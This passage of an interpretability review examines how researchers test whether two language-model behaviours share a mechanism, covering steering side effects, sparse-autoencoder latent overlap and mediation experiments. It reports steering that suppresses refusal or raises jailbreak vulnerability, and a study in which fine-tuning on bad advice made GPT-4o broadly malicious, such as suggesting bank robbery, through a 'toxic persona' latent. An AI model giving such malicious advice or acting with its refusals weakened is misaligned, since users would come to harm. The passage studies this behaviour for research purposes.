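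The smaller numbers in the table may be partly noise. Each test of social behaviour has about 110 prompts. If steering flips 10 per cent of the verdicts at random, half in each direction, the net change has a standard deviation of √(0.1/110), or about 3 percentage points. The values of 3.7 and 4.2 are not far above this. The effect of suppressing refusal on social behaviours is much larger and almost entirely harmful, so it needs another explanation.

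### An impure vector

A steering vector may contain a component that drives the second behaviour directly, for example because the prompts used to compute it differed in both traits. The side effect should then depend on how the researcher computed the vector. This happened when Siu and colleagues used two methods, PCA and CAA, to steer Llama to invent fewer facts. Both methods worked, but PCA also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while CAA made it do so more often. If inventing fewer facts had itself caused the side effect, both methods should have produced the same one.

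A more direct test is to remove the suspected component and steer again. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) did this with a vector that made Qwen2.5-7B more concise but also more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Removing a single direction reduced the vulnerability, and the model's replies stayed concise. The direction that increased the vulnerability was therefore not needed for conciseness.

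*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed each steering vector's projection onto the second behaviour's direction at every layer, but the second behaviour still appeared, at rates of up to 60, 70 and 80 per cent in three cases. Overlap between the two measured directions therefore can't fully explain the side effect. The steering vector could still contain another direction that produces the second behaviour, because a model can have many orthogonal directions with the same effect and this test removes only one of them.

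The two traits may also go together in the training data. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along one axis of cultural values also moved models along another. The two axes have a correlation of 0.47 across countries in the World Values Survey. Given this correlation, a model trained on human text might link the two values internally, or it might process them separately while the prompts for one also express the other.

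### General damage

Adding a large vector can push activations outside their usual range, where later layers may respond in ways that have little to do with the intended behaviour. If this is the cause, unrelated vectors of the same length should have similar side effects, and the model's text should get worse at the same time.

To test this, researchers add random vectors of equal length at the same layer and tokens. They should use several, since a single random vector may have an unusual effect by chance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and keeps each one fixed across prompts and answer formats. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, found that rotating them in random planes had little or no effect in five of six models.

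However, random vectors are a weak control. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a random vector lies mostly outside the space they span, so later layers may respond to it less than to a vector computed from real prompts. A vector for an unrelated behaviour, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control.

Researchers can also vary the strength α and plot a dose-response curve. Braun points out that both off-range activations and unintended changes to other features become more of a problem at higher strengths, so a rising curve alone doesn't distinguish them. It helps to steer both ways and split the change in the second behaviour's score s:

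odd part = [s(α) − s(−α)] / 2
even part = [s(α) + s(−α)] / 2 − s(0)

Reversing the steering vector should usually reverse the effect of a coupling, whereas damage often lowers the score in both directions. The change in score therefore has an odd part from coupling and an even part from damage. If the score is 2.0 without steering, 2.3 at +α and 1.5 at −α, the odd part is (2.3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.4 and the even part is (2.3 + 1.5)/2 − 2.0 = −0.1.

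Ong and colleagues used equally spaced strengths on both sides of zero, so any effect that depends only on the size of the strength, not its sign, cancels out of their slopes. To maintain text quality, they allowed only strengths at which the text was not too repetitive and the unsteered model's perplexity on it, a measure of how surprising the model finds each token, rose by at most 20 per cent. A later check showed that they had steered three behaviours in Gemma-3-4B at 2.5 times the highest acceptable strength, so those side effects may be inflated.

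General damage is a poor explanation for the sycophancy that followed refusal suppression, because reasoning scores changed by only about one point. It may explain more of the side effects at stronger settings. When Siu and colleagues dropped their limit on changes to next-token probabilities, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering. But the intended effects were also stronger at these settings, so damage may not account for the whole increase.

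### A change of style or length

Steering may make replies shorter or less elaborate, which can affect many other traits at once. Ong and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind that accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in the side effects they measured. If the change in style causes the side effects, other ways of shortening replies, such as asking for a short one, should have similar effects.

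Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. They gave GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B the opening messages of 200 conversations, with or without an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response". Qwen3-8B then compared a reply written with the instruction to one written without it, and judged which showed a given trait more strongly. Concise replies won 25.6 per cent of the comparisons for expertise and 23.2 per cent for helpfulness, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Neither an impure vector nor off-range activations can be the cause, because the researchers used a prompt.

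Length probably explains part of why asking for conciseness reduced perceived expertise. The models usually wrote more when asked to be expert and less when asked to be concise. But length is not the whole explanation, because asking for efficiency shortened replies to a similar extent and reduced perceived expertise less.

Cho and colleagues also tried to restore expertise in Llama's concise replies with a steering vector. The win rate for expertise rose from 28 to 66 per cent, but the rate for conciseness fell from 81 to 37 per cent. They suggest that a reply must reach a minimum length to sound expert. That requirement would produce the trade-off even if the model used entirely separate components for the two traits.

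Comparing steered and unsteered replies of the same length would test this, because word count could not explain any remaining gap in expertise. Where too few replies match in length, a researcher can adjust the scores statistically. Ong and colleagues used unsteered replies to estimate how each score depends on length, then subtracted the part predicted by length from all scores. After this adjustment, the main pattern in the side effects accounted for 71 to 76 per cent of the variance, up from 56 to 65 per cent. In a separate calculation, a model in which steering acts only through length explained 11 to 19 per cent of the variance in side effects. However, replies of equal length can still differ in how many examples or explanations they contain, so matching length does not fully control for elaboration.

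### Text that prompts the second behaviour

A language model generates each token based on the preceding text, including its own output. If steering towards politeness makes a reply begin with "I'm sorry", the model may continue with a refusal simply because refusals often follow those words. The side effect would be small at the first token, grow later in the reply and persist even if the researcher stopped steering after the opening.

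One can separate this path from the direct effect by controlling the text. Let Y(s, t) be the probability of the second behaviour at the next token, where s is 1 with steering and 0 without, and t is the text so far, written either by the steered model (t₁) or by the unsteered one (t₀). Then

Y(1, t₁) − Y(0, t₀) = [Y(1, t₀) − Y(0, t₀)] + [Y(1, t₁) − Y(1, t₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of steering on fixed text, and the second is the effect of the changed text. If Y(0, t₀) = 20 per cent, Y(1, t₀) = 25 per cent and Y(1, t₁) = 50 per cent, the total effect is 30 percentage points, of which 25 come from the changed text.

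In Siu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model writes only one token, so text it has already written cannot explain the changes in bias or moral judgement. In the tests of social behaviours, the model writes up to 64 tokens, so its earlier text could explain the changes. For example, if steering stops the model from objecting in its first sentence, it may well agree with the user in the next.

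When a test scores the next token, steering can change the result by shifting the model's preference for an answer label rather than for what the answer means. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the average standardised effect, after adjusting for random vectors, was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with reversed ones. Researchers should therefore swap the labels or score the full wording of each answer.

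### Ceiling effects

A score near its maximum has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose that steering raises the log-odds of a safe answer by 1 on half the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other half. If the model starts with a 50 per cent chance of a safe answer on every prompt, the average stays at 50 per cent. If it starts at 95 per cent, the two halves move to 98 and 87 per cent, and the average falls to about 93. Steering then appears to make the model less safe, even though the average log-odds have not changed.

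This may be one reason harmful changes account for 84 per cent of the entanglement in Siu and colleagues' data, since a model that starts with good scores has more room to get worse than to improve. A ceiling can also make a coupling look one-way if only one of the two behaviours has room to change. Using prompts with intermediate starting scores avoids much of the problem, as does measuring log-odds instead of percentages.

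Judges can also cause ceiling effects. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a language model used as a judge gave all the systems near-maximum scores on several criteria for teaching materials, although expert teachers saw clear differences.

### A judge that counts the same words twice

If steering makes a model write "I could be wrong" more often, a judge may count the phrase as evidence of both humility and honesty, so one change in wording raises both scores. Judges may also show a halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures this effect in essay scoring by fitting a statistical model to the scores and examining the patterns that model doesn't explain. It uses trained human raters as the comparison.

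Judging each trait separately reduces the halo effect, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) presents one criterion at a time in its main experiments. But the same phrase can still count towards two traits. A stronger control is to add a second judge from another model family, with differently worded rubrics that name the evidence required for each trait. Two judges using the same rubrics could agree and still make the same mistake. One can also remove the suspicious phrase from the replies and score them again.

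Ong and colleagues scored each behaviour separately and tested whether overlapping definitions could explain their results. They looked at pairs of behaviours where, in unsteered text, a high score for one nearly always came with a low score for the other. These pairs made up 12 to 17 per cent of the significant side effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so contradictory definitions are not a major source of the side effects.

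The definitions could matter more in the refusal example. GPT-4o judged all the social behaviours, and its rubric for prolonging the conversation includes whether the model tries to create a sense of friendship. If a user asks the model to be their friend, declining is a refusal and agreeing may count as the unwanted behaviour. Suppressing refusal would then worsen the score almost by definition.

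### What does disagreement between models imply?

If steering has opposite side effects in two models, there is no general rule that one behaviour promotes the other. The two behaviours may still be linked in each model, but with opposite signs, so a claim about mechanism should name the model. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models store more features than they have dimensions, which would make unrelated features overlap in ways that differ between models. They call their results descriptive rather than causal.

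The opposite political shifts in Gemma and Llama may have simpler causes. The search over steering strengths included negative values, and for PCA it selected −3 at layer 6 in Gemma but +1 at layer 14 in Llama. The two interventions therefore pushed in opposite directions relative to their training examples, and at different depths. Under the standard settings, 67 per cent of Llama's answers to the political questions and 35 per cent of Gemma's were invalid, compared with 0.1 per cent of Qwen's, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead. Unless they balanced the order of the answers, a bias towards one letter could also have appeared as a political shift.

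Agreement between models is better evidence, but three models tested with the same prompts and the same judge can also share an artefact.

### Why is a missing side effect weak evidence?

Steering may cause no side effects because it is too weak to change anything. In Siu and colleagues' validation tests, the settings chosen for CAA, PCA and LAT made models comply with only 1 to 7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 54 to 80 per cent for ACE and DIM. If CAA leaves sycophancy unchanged, this is not evidence that refusal and sycophancy have separate mechanisms, because CAA hardly changed refusal either.

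The test may also be too insensitive. With 110 prompts and a standard error of 3 points, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 8 points. Ong and colleagues' much larger experiment could typically detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points on their four-point scale. But they averaged over six situations, so an effect of 0.6 points in only one would average out to 0.1 and could easily be missed.

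The prompts may also give the second behaviour no opportunity to appear. To avoid this, Ong and colleagues wrote prompts that make a behaviour a realistic option without asking for it.

Finally, the model may have backup components. Suppose two heads compute the same signal and a later layer uses whichever is larger. Suppressing one head leaves the second behaviour intact, even if that behaviour normally depends on that head. Later layers could also partly cancel the change. A missing side effect would then show that the model can do without the component, but the model may still normally use it.

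To support a claim of no side effect, a researcher should run an equivalence test, which means choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data exclude anything larger. If the limit is 5 points, a confidence interval from −1 to 2 supports the claim, while one from −6 to 7 does not, although both include zero. For example, Ong and colleagues found near-zero correlations between cosine with the refusal direction and effect on refusal, but these failed an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2.

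### What can we infer after the controls?

Suppose a side effect is much larger than the one random or unrelated vectors produce, reverses when the vector is reversed, and persists when length is matched, when the text is fixed and when a second judge is used. The researcher can then conclude that adding this vector at this layer of this model changes processing that the second behaviour depends on. The vector may still do this through a component unrelated to the behaviour it was meant to steer.

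Comparing several vectors for the same behaviour, made from different prompts and by different methods, can help to test whether a side effect follows from the change in that behaviour or comes from the individual vectors. If three of them raise honesty by 10, 20 and 30 points and refusal by 5, 10 and 15, the constant ratio suggests that the change in refusal follows from the change in honesty. If the ratio varies widely or changes sign, as it did for PCA and CAA in Llama, the side effect probably comes from the individual vectors.

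A constant ratio would be good evidence of coupling under steering. But to find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism in normal operation, a researcher has to hold the suspected component fixed while the model processes ordinary prompts.

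## What does it show when two behaviours share sparse-autoencoder latents?

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find candidate components to hold fixed, because autoencoders offer thousands of latents and require no steering. If a latent is active for both honesty and refusal, both behaviours could depend on it, but the overlap could also result from how the researcher chose the latents.

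### Measuring the overlap

The usual procedure gives every latent a score for each behaviour, such as how much more active it is on prompts that show the behaviour than on prompts that do not. The researcher keeps the k latents with the highest scores for each behaviour and compares the two sets, A and B, by their intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The intersection over union (IoU) of two sets of latents is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Pandey's lists of 100 latents for sycophancy and for factual lying had 21 to 41 in common, so their IoU was between 0.12 (21/179) and 0.26 (41/159).

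Two lists of k latents drawn at random from a dictionary (the full set of latents in one autoencoder) of size n would share k²/n latents on average. Two lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 would share 0.6, for an IoU of about 0.003. With a dictionary of 65,536, they would share only 0.15. An overlap of 41 is therefore 67 times the chance level in the smaller dictionary and 269 times in the larger one, so the multiple depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the behaviours.

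Random draws from all latents are also too easy a baseline to beat, because most latents stay at zero on any given kind of prompt and could never have entered either list. If only 500 latents are ever active on the prompts in question, two unrelated lists of 100 would share 20 on average. Latents that are active on almost all text also inflate the overlap. If 20 of them enter both lists, the lists share at least 20 latents even if the other 80 in each are unrelated. Scoring latents by the difference between two sets of prompts removes many of these common latents, but scoring by frequency alone keeps them. Long lists are also a problem, as with the shared core of refusal latents.

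Nor is the overlap independent of the angle between the two behaviours' directions. Suppose that each latent reads the residual stream along a random direction, and that its score for a behaviour is the component of the difference in means along that direction. Across latents, the scores for two behaviours then have a correlation equal to c, the cosine between the two differences in means. For the top 100 of 16,384 such latents, the normal distribution gives these expected overlaps:

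| Cosine c | Shared latents | Multiple of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 11 | 17 |
| 0.8 | about 35 | 57 |

These latents have no meaning, yet they overlap far more than random draws would. Pandey reports cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between the two behaviours' directions, for which the same calculation gives about 8 to 36 shared latents. The observed overlap of 21 to 41 is somewhat higher, but much of it could just reflect the cosine. A template or topic that inflates the cosine would also inflate the overlap.

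### Three kinds of similarity between latents

Counting shared latents treats two latents as either identical or unrelated. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three graded measures instead. They compare latents from different dictionaries trained at the same point in a model, but the definitions also work within one dictionary. For latents j and k, with activations z and decoder directions d of length 1,

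decoder similarity = d_j·d_k

co-activation = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²])

causal similarity = E[e_j·e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² E‖e_k‖²)

Here E is the average over inputs, and e_j is the change in the model's output caused by removing latent j's contribution, z_j d_j, from the residual stream. Decoder similarity compares the directions the latents add to the residual stream, co-activation compares when they are active, and causal similarity compares how removing them changes the output.

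Co-activation does not subtract the latents' average activations, so latents that are often active score highly even when they are unrelated. Two independent latents that are each on for 90 per cent of tokens, always at the same strength, have a co-activation of 0.9.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can vary independently, even in a dictionary that reconstructs the activations perfectly. For instance, if two latents write the same direction but one is active on half the inputs and the other on the remaining half, their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0. If two latents always activate together at equal strength but write orthogonal directions, their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair if one matches latents by decoder direction and the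 other by activation.

Causal similarity combines the two in a simple way if the Jacobian J from the autoencoder's layer to the output is the same for every input. Removing a small contribution changes the output by

e_j = −z_j J d_j

The dot product of two such changes is z_j z_k (Jd_j·Jd_k). Only the activations vary between inputs, so the rest comes out of the average:

E[e_j·e_k] = E[z_j z_k] (Jd_j·Jd_k)

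In the same way, E‖e_j‖² = E[z_j²] ‖Jd_j‖². Dividing gives

causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)

For example, suppose there are three equally common prompts, on which latent j has activations 3, 4 and 0 and latent k has 0, 4 and 3. Their co-activation is 16/25 = 0.64. Let their decoder directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that their decoder similarity is 0, and let

J = [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]]

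Then Jd_j = (1, 0) and Jd_k = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The causal similarity is 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.38, although the decoder directions are orthogonal.

With a constant Jacobian, the causal similarity cannot exceed the co-activation, because the absolute value of the cosine is at most 1. Causal similarity is therefore a poor test of whether two behaviours share later components. For example, honesty and refusal might rely on two latents that are never active on the same prompt but write the same direction, which the same later components then read. The causal similarity of these latents would be 0. The second factor, cos(Jd_j, Jd_k), is more informative here on its own. If J varies between inputs, the formula no longer holds exactly, and the limit becomes a version of co-activation that gives more weight to inputs on which the latents have larger effects.

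### Splitting and absorption

Both the lists and the similarities depend on which latents training produced, and training can divide the same information among latents in more than one way. In splitting, several specialised latents replace a general one, often when the dictionary gets larger. Some of these may correspond to real distinctions in the model, but an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that others may not. The data came from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

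Splitting can hide a link between behaviours. Suppose a model has one variable for harm, and the dictionary divides it into one latent for harm in computing and another for harm in medicine. If a researcher tests refusal on requests for malware and honesty on questions about drugs, the two lists may not share a harm latent. Splitting can also exaggerate a link. If both sets of prompts cover all contexts and the variable has split into 20 latents, all 20 may appear in both lists of 100. The IoU is then 0.11 instead of 0.005, although the behaviours still share only one variable.

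In absorption, a general latent falls silent on some of the inputs it should respond to, because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution there. Chanin and colleagues showed why training favours this, and Shi and colleagues give a short version of the derivation. Let w₁ be a unit vector for a general feature, such as a harmful request, and w₂ an orthogonal one for a specific feature that occurs only together with it, such as a request about explosives. The activation h is then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Take two latents that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

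z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂)·h),  d₁ = w₁

z₂ = ReLU(w₂·h),  d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

When h = w₁, only z₁ is on, and the reconstruction is correct. When h = w₁ + w₂, the activations are z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

This is correct for every δ, but the sparsity penalty acts on the sum of the activations, which is 2 − δ. Raising δ from 0 to 1 halves the penalty on these inputs and switches the general latent off. (At δ = 1, d₂ has length √2. Rescaling it to length 1 raises z₂ to √2, so the sum is about 1.41, still below 2.) The derivation covers only this family of solutions and does not prove that the best dictionary always absorbs.

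In a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on words beginning with S but inactive on "short", where a latent for the word "short" is active instead. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction of a first-letter probe from the "short" latent's contribution, so that latent had been carrying the information about the first letter.

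If the explosives latent has absorbed the general harm latent, refusals of requests about explosives and warnings about fraud may share no harm latent, even though the model represents both as harmful. Absorption can also create overlap, because the explosives latent then carries both a topic and a judgement of harm. It may therefore appear in the lists for both refusal, which depends on the harm, and technical vocabulary, which depends on the topic. Looking for similar decoder directions doesn't always reveal absorption. In the derivation, the two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71 at δ = 1, but the latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the first-letter probe.

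### Do other dictionaries contain the same latents?

An overlap found in one dictionary would be more convincing if a second dictionary, trained on the same activations, had the same latents, but often it doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched the latents of each pair one to one and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of about 33,000 latents were shared in Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30 per cent of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased the agreement. Many of the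 unmatched latents still had descriptions that predicted well when they would be active, so a clear description doesn't show that a latent will reappear in another dictionary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent had a counterpart in another run about 75 per cent of the time on average. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures is not surprising, because they required only the decoder directions to match and their model and dictionaries were mostly smaller. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Overlap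 among stable latents is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap among unstable ones.

They also found that the unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces, and suggest that each run learns different axes for the same region. These subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, so we should expect some similarity between them. But the choice of axes affects the overlap. Suppose that behaviour A adds (1, 0) to the model's activations and behaviour B adds (0, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each gives an IoU of 0. Another dictionary might have latents along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Latent activations can't be negative, so A uses the latents for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and B uses those for (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The IoU is now 1/3, although the model hasn't changed. Repeating the analysis with several seeds would show how much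 of an overlap depends on the axes each dictionary learned.

The latents may also capture less about the model than the autoencoder's reconstruction scores suggest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

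Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. The version closest to ordinary training kept each decoder direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. It nearly matched fully trained autoencoders in how well plain-language descriptions fitted its latents (0.88 against 0.90 on an automated test), and it did as well or better at editing facts. However, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to that start, which leaves plenty of room to learn in thousands of dimensions. The stricter version, which froze the decoder directions completely, is more informative. It explained much less variance than ordinary training (0.58 against 0.85 in one comparison) and was worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74). But its best single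 latent identified concepts such as a text's topic or sentiment as accurately as a trained autoencoder's did (0.70). Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Choosing the top latents for a behaviour is the same kind of search. A researcher could therefore also compute the overlap in an autoencoder with frozen random directions, and give weight only to any additional overlap in the trained one. Similar caution applies to the latents' labels. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found it hard to distinguish latents with similar themes in Llama 3.1, and the effects of steering with them varied with the layer, strength and context.

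### Reused latents with varying effects

A latent that is real, stable and active for both behaviours may still affect them differently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three types of autoencoder (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka) on Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had about 65,000 latents, and the types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents.

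Four of their five tasks give the model a pattern to follow within the prompt:

- in copying, it must find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and repeat the word that came next;
- in labelling, it learns which trigger words go with which label;
- in rule completion, it applies statements about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin";
- in translation, it follows examples of word pairs in two languages.

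The fifth task is factual and is about which country a city is in. For the four pattern tasks, Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active at the last token on at least 90 per cent of all examples, and on at least 90 per cent of the questions in at least 90 per cent of the groups of similar prompts. This left 4 to 78 latents per task. The table gives the largest overlaps they report. The numbers of shared latents follow from the IoU and the set sizes.

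| Autoencoder | Tasks | Set sizes | Shared | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Copying, labelling | 5 and 9 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka | Labelling, translation | 14 and 16 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Matryoshka | Labelling, rules | 14 and 20 | 8 | 0.31 |
| ReLU | Labelling, rules | 25 and 78 | 12 | 0.13 |

The ReLU autoencoder has the lowest IoU but the most shared latents. Its two sets contain 25 and 78 latents, so its IoU cannot exceed 25/78 = 0.32, and part of the apparent lack of reuse comes from the unequal sizes. Random draws would give at most 0.03 shared latents on average in any row. But the selection rule does not check whether a latent is less active on other text, so a latent that is active on nearly all text would enter all four lists.

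To test whether the latents matter, the team ablated each task's set and compared the result with ablating other latents of similar frequency and strength. Removing the nine TopK latents for labelling reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine others left it at 94 per cent on average. Ablating the selected sets reduced accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although for copying with the ReLU type the gap was only 96 versus 98 per cent. The comparison latents can't have been perfect matches, since most latents active that often would have met the selection rule. The team ablated whole sets, not just the shared latents, so the damage to both tasks could come from latents the tasks do not share.

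None of the latents from the pattern tasks appeared in the sets for the factual task. This may reflect how the latents were selected rather than separate mechanisms. The ReLU set for the factual task contained 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, so a random draw of 78 latents would have included about 15 of them. An overlap of zero is far below chance, which suggests that the two selection methods exclude each other's latents. The factual method picks latents whose values can be swapped between cities to change the country, and a latent that is active on almost every prompt is unlikely to help with that. Hoang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the selected sets.

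They then tested whether each latent has a consistent effect by removing it on up to 64 prompts where it was active and recording the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. They computed the average cosine between pairs of these changes. A high average means that the latent pushes the output the same way on every prompt. When the average was low, they looked for other patterns, such as two opposite effects or effects confined to a few dimensions.

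Of the 239 selections from the pattern tasks, three had one consistent direction, three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of these categories. For the factual task, 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data had one direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with some low-dimensional structure.

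These results also test the formula for causal similarity. If the Jacobian were constant, removing latent j would change the output by −z_j Jd_j, which has the same direction on every prompt, so nearly all latents would have had one consistent effect. Hardly any did, so the factorisation is only a rough guide to what latents do across prompts. Some latents may have narrowly missed the study's thresholds, but the gap is too large for near misses to be the main reason. The study covers only one layer of one small model.

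A latent can have a definite function even if its effect on the output is diffuse. For example, a latent that helps to copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Two behaviours could therefore share a mechanism through a latent whose effects on the output look unrelated. But if a shared latent has a different effect on each prompt, we can't predict its effect on refusal from its effect on honesty.

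When the same latent is on both behaviours' lists, both sets of prompts contain something that its encoder detects. That might be a cue the behaviours have in common, a variable they both use, or a word that happens to be in both sets. If ablating that latent alone changes both behaviours, the case for a shared variable is much stronger. Finding no shared latents is even weaker evidence about the mechanisms than finding one, because feature splitting, feature absorption, a different seed or the selection rule can each produce that result.

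### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went well beyond counting shared latents. They studied emergent misalignment, discovered by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Bad car advice and encouragement to rob banks have little in common on the surface, so the researchers looked for a link inside the model.

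They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then gave 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment to GPT-4o before and after various kinds of harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate's decoder direction, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than 10 per cent of replies were incoherent. They kept the ten with the strongest effects.

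The strongest was latent 10, numbered for its place in the ranking, which the team calls the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Their decoder directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents, so some may be parts of a single feature that was split.

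Adding latent 10's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team had chosen the ten latents for their effect when added, so the first result was to be expected. Subtraction is more informative because it shows that the same directions matter in models whose misalignment came from training rather than steering. The increase in latent 10's activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, whatever the subject of the training data.

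Wang and colleagues also connected latent 10 to the narrow behaviour by steering the original GPT-4o with it and measuring the model's loss on each set of training data. A lower loss means that the model assigns the responses a higher probability. The loss fell for all the sets of incorrect advice and rose for almost all the sets of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the latent more active, and the more active latent then produces malice elsewhere. This explains how narrow training could have a broad effect, which a list of shared latents could not do.

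Latent 10 was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Different latents affect different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with latent 10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for satire did increase factual errors. The result for latent 10 seems slightly at odds with the lower loss on incorrect advice, unless the latent makes that advice more likely because it is reckless, not because it is false. Models trained on different data also had different mixtures of active latents and misbehaved in different ways.

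Subtracting latent 10's direction may also suppress misalignment that arose through other latents, so the experiments do not establish how much of fine-tuning's effect passes through latent 10. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents produce behaviour, and suggest studying the circuits involved. They also found a case that latent 10 does not explain. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some sets of human-written answers produced replies that the grader marked as misaligned, along with many incoherent ones, while latent 10 stayed largely inactive.

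## Which experiments can establish that two behaviours share a mechanism?

Cosine similarity, steering side effects and shared latents can suggest which components two behaviours share. To find out whether both behaviours depend on those components, a researcher has to intervene on them.

### Holding the suspected components fixed

A component mediates an effect if the effect passes through it. The usual test is to stop the component from changing and see how much of the effect remains. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) traces the idea to Pearl (2001) and describes a common version for factual recall. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and store its activations, then run it on a corrupted prompt. They repeat the corrupted run with one component set to its stored value. If this makes the right answer likely again, that component carries information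 the answer depends on.

For two behaviours A and B, the researcher first finds the components that matter most for A on ordinary prompts. B should play no part in this choice. The researcher then runs the model on the same text with and without steering towards A, and overwrites the candidates' outputs in the steered run with those from the unsteered run. For replies longer than one token, both runs have to read the same text so far at every step. Here is an invented example, with changes in percentage points:

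| Steering towards A | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing held fixed | 40 | 20 |
| Candidates held fixed | 10 | 4 |
| Matched random set held fixed | 38 | 19 |

Holding the candidates fixed removes 75 per cent of the effect on A and 80 per cent of the effect on B. Holding the random set fixed removes only 5 per cent of each, so the number of components held fixed does not explain the larger reductions. Most of both effects therefore passes through the candidates.

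The random set should contain the same number of heads and MLPs from the same layers. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a similar control when it removes parameters from language models and tests how well they still predict brain activity. It spreads the removals proportionally over layers and components, and compares the results with those from the intact model and a model with random removals.

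Other results would have meant something else:

| Candidates fixed (A, B) | Random set fixed (A, B) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
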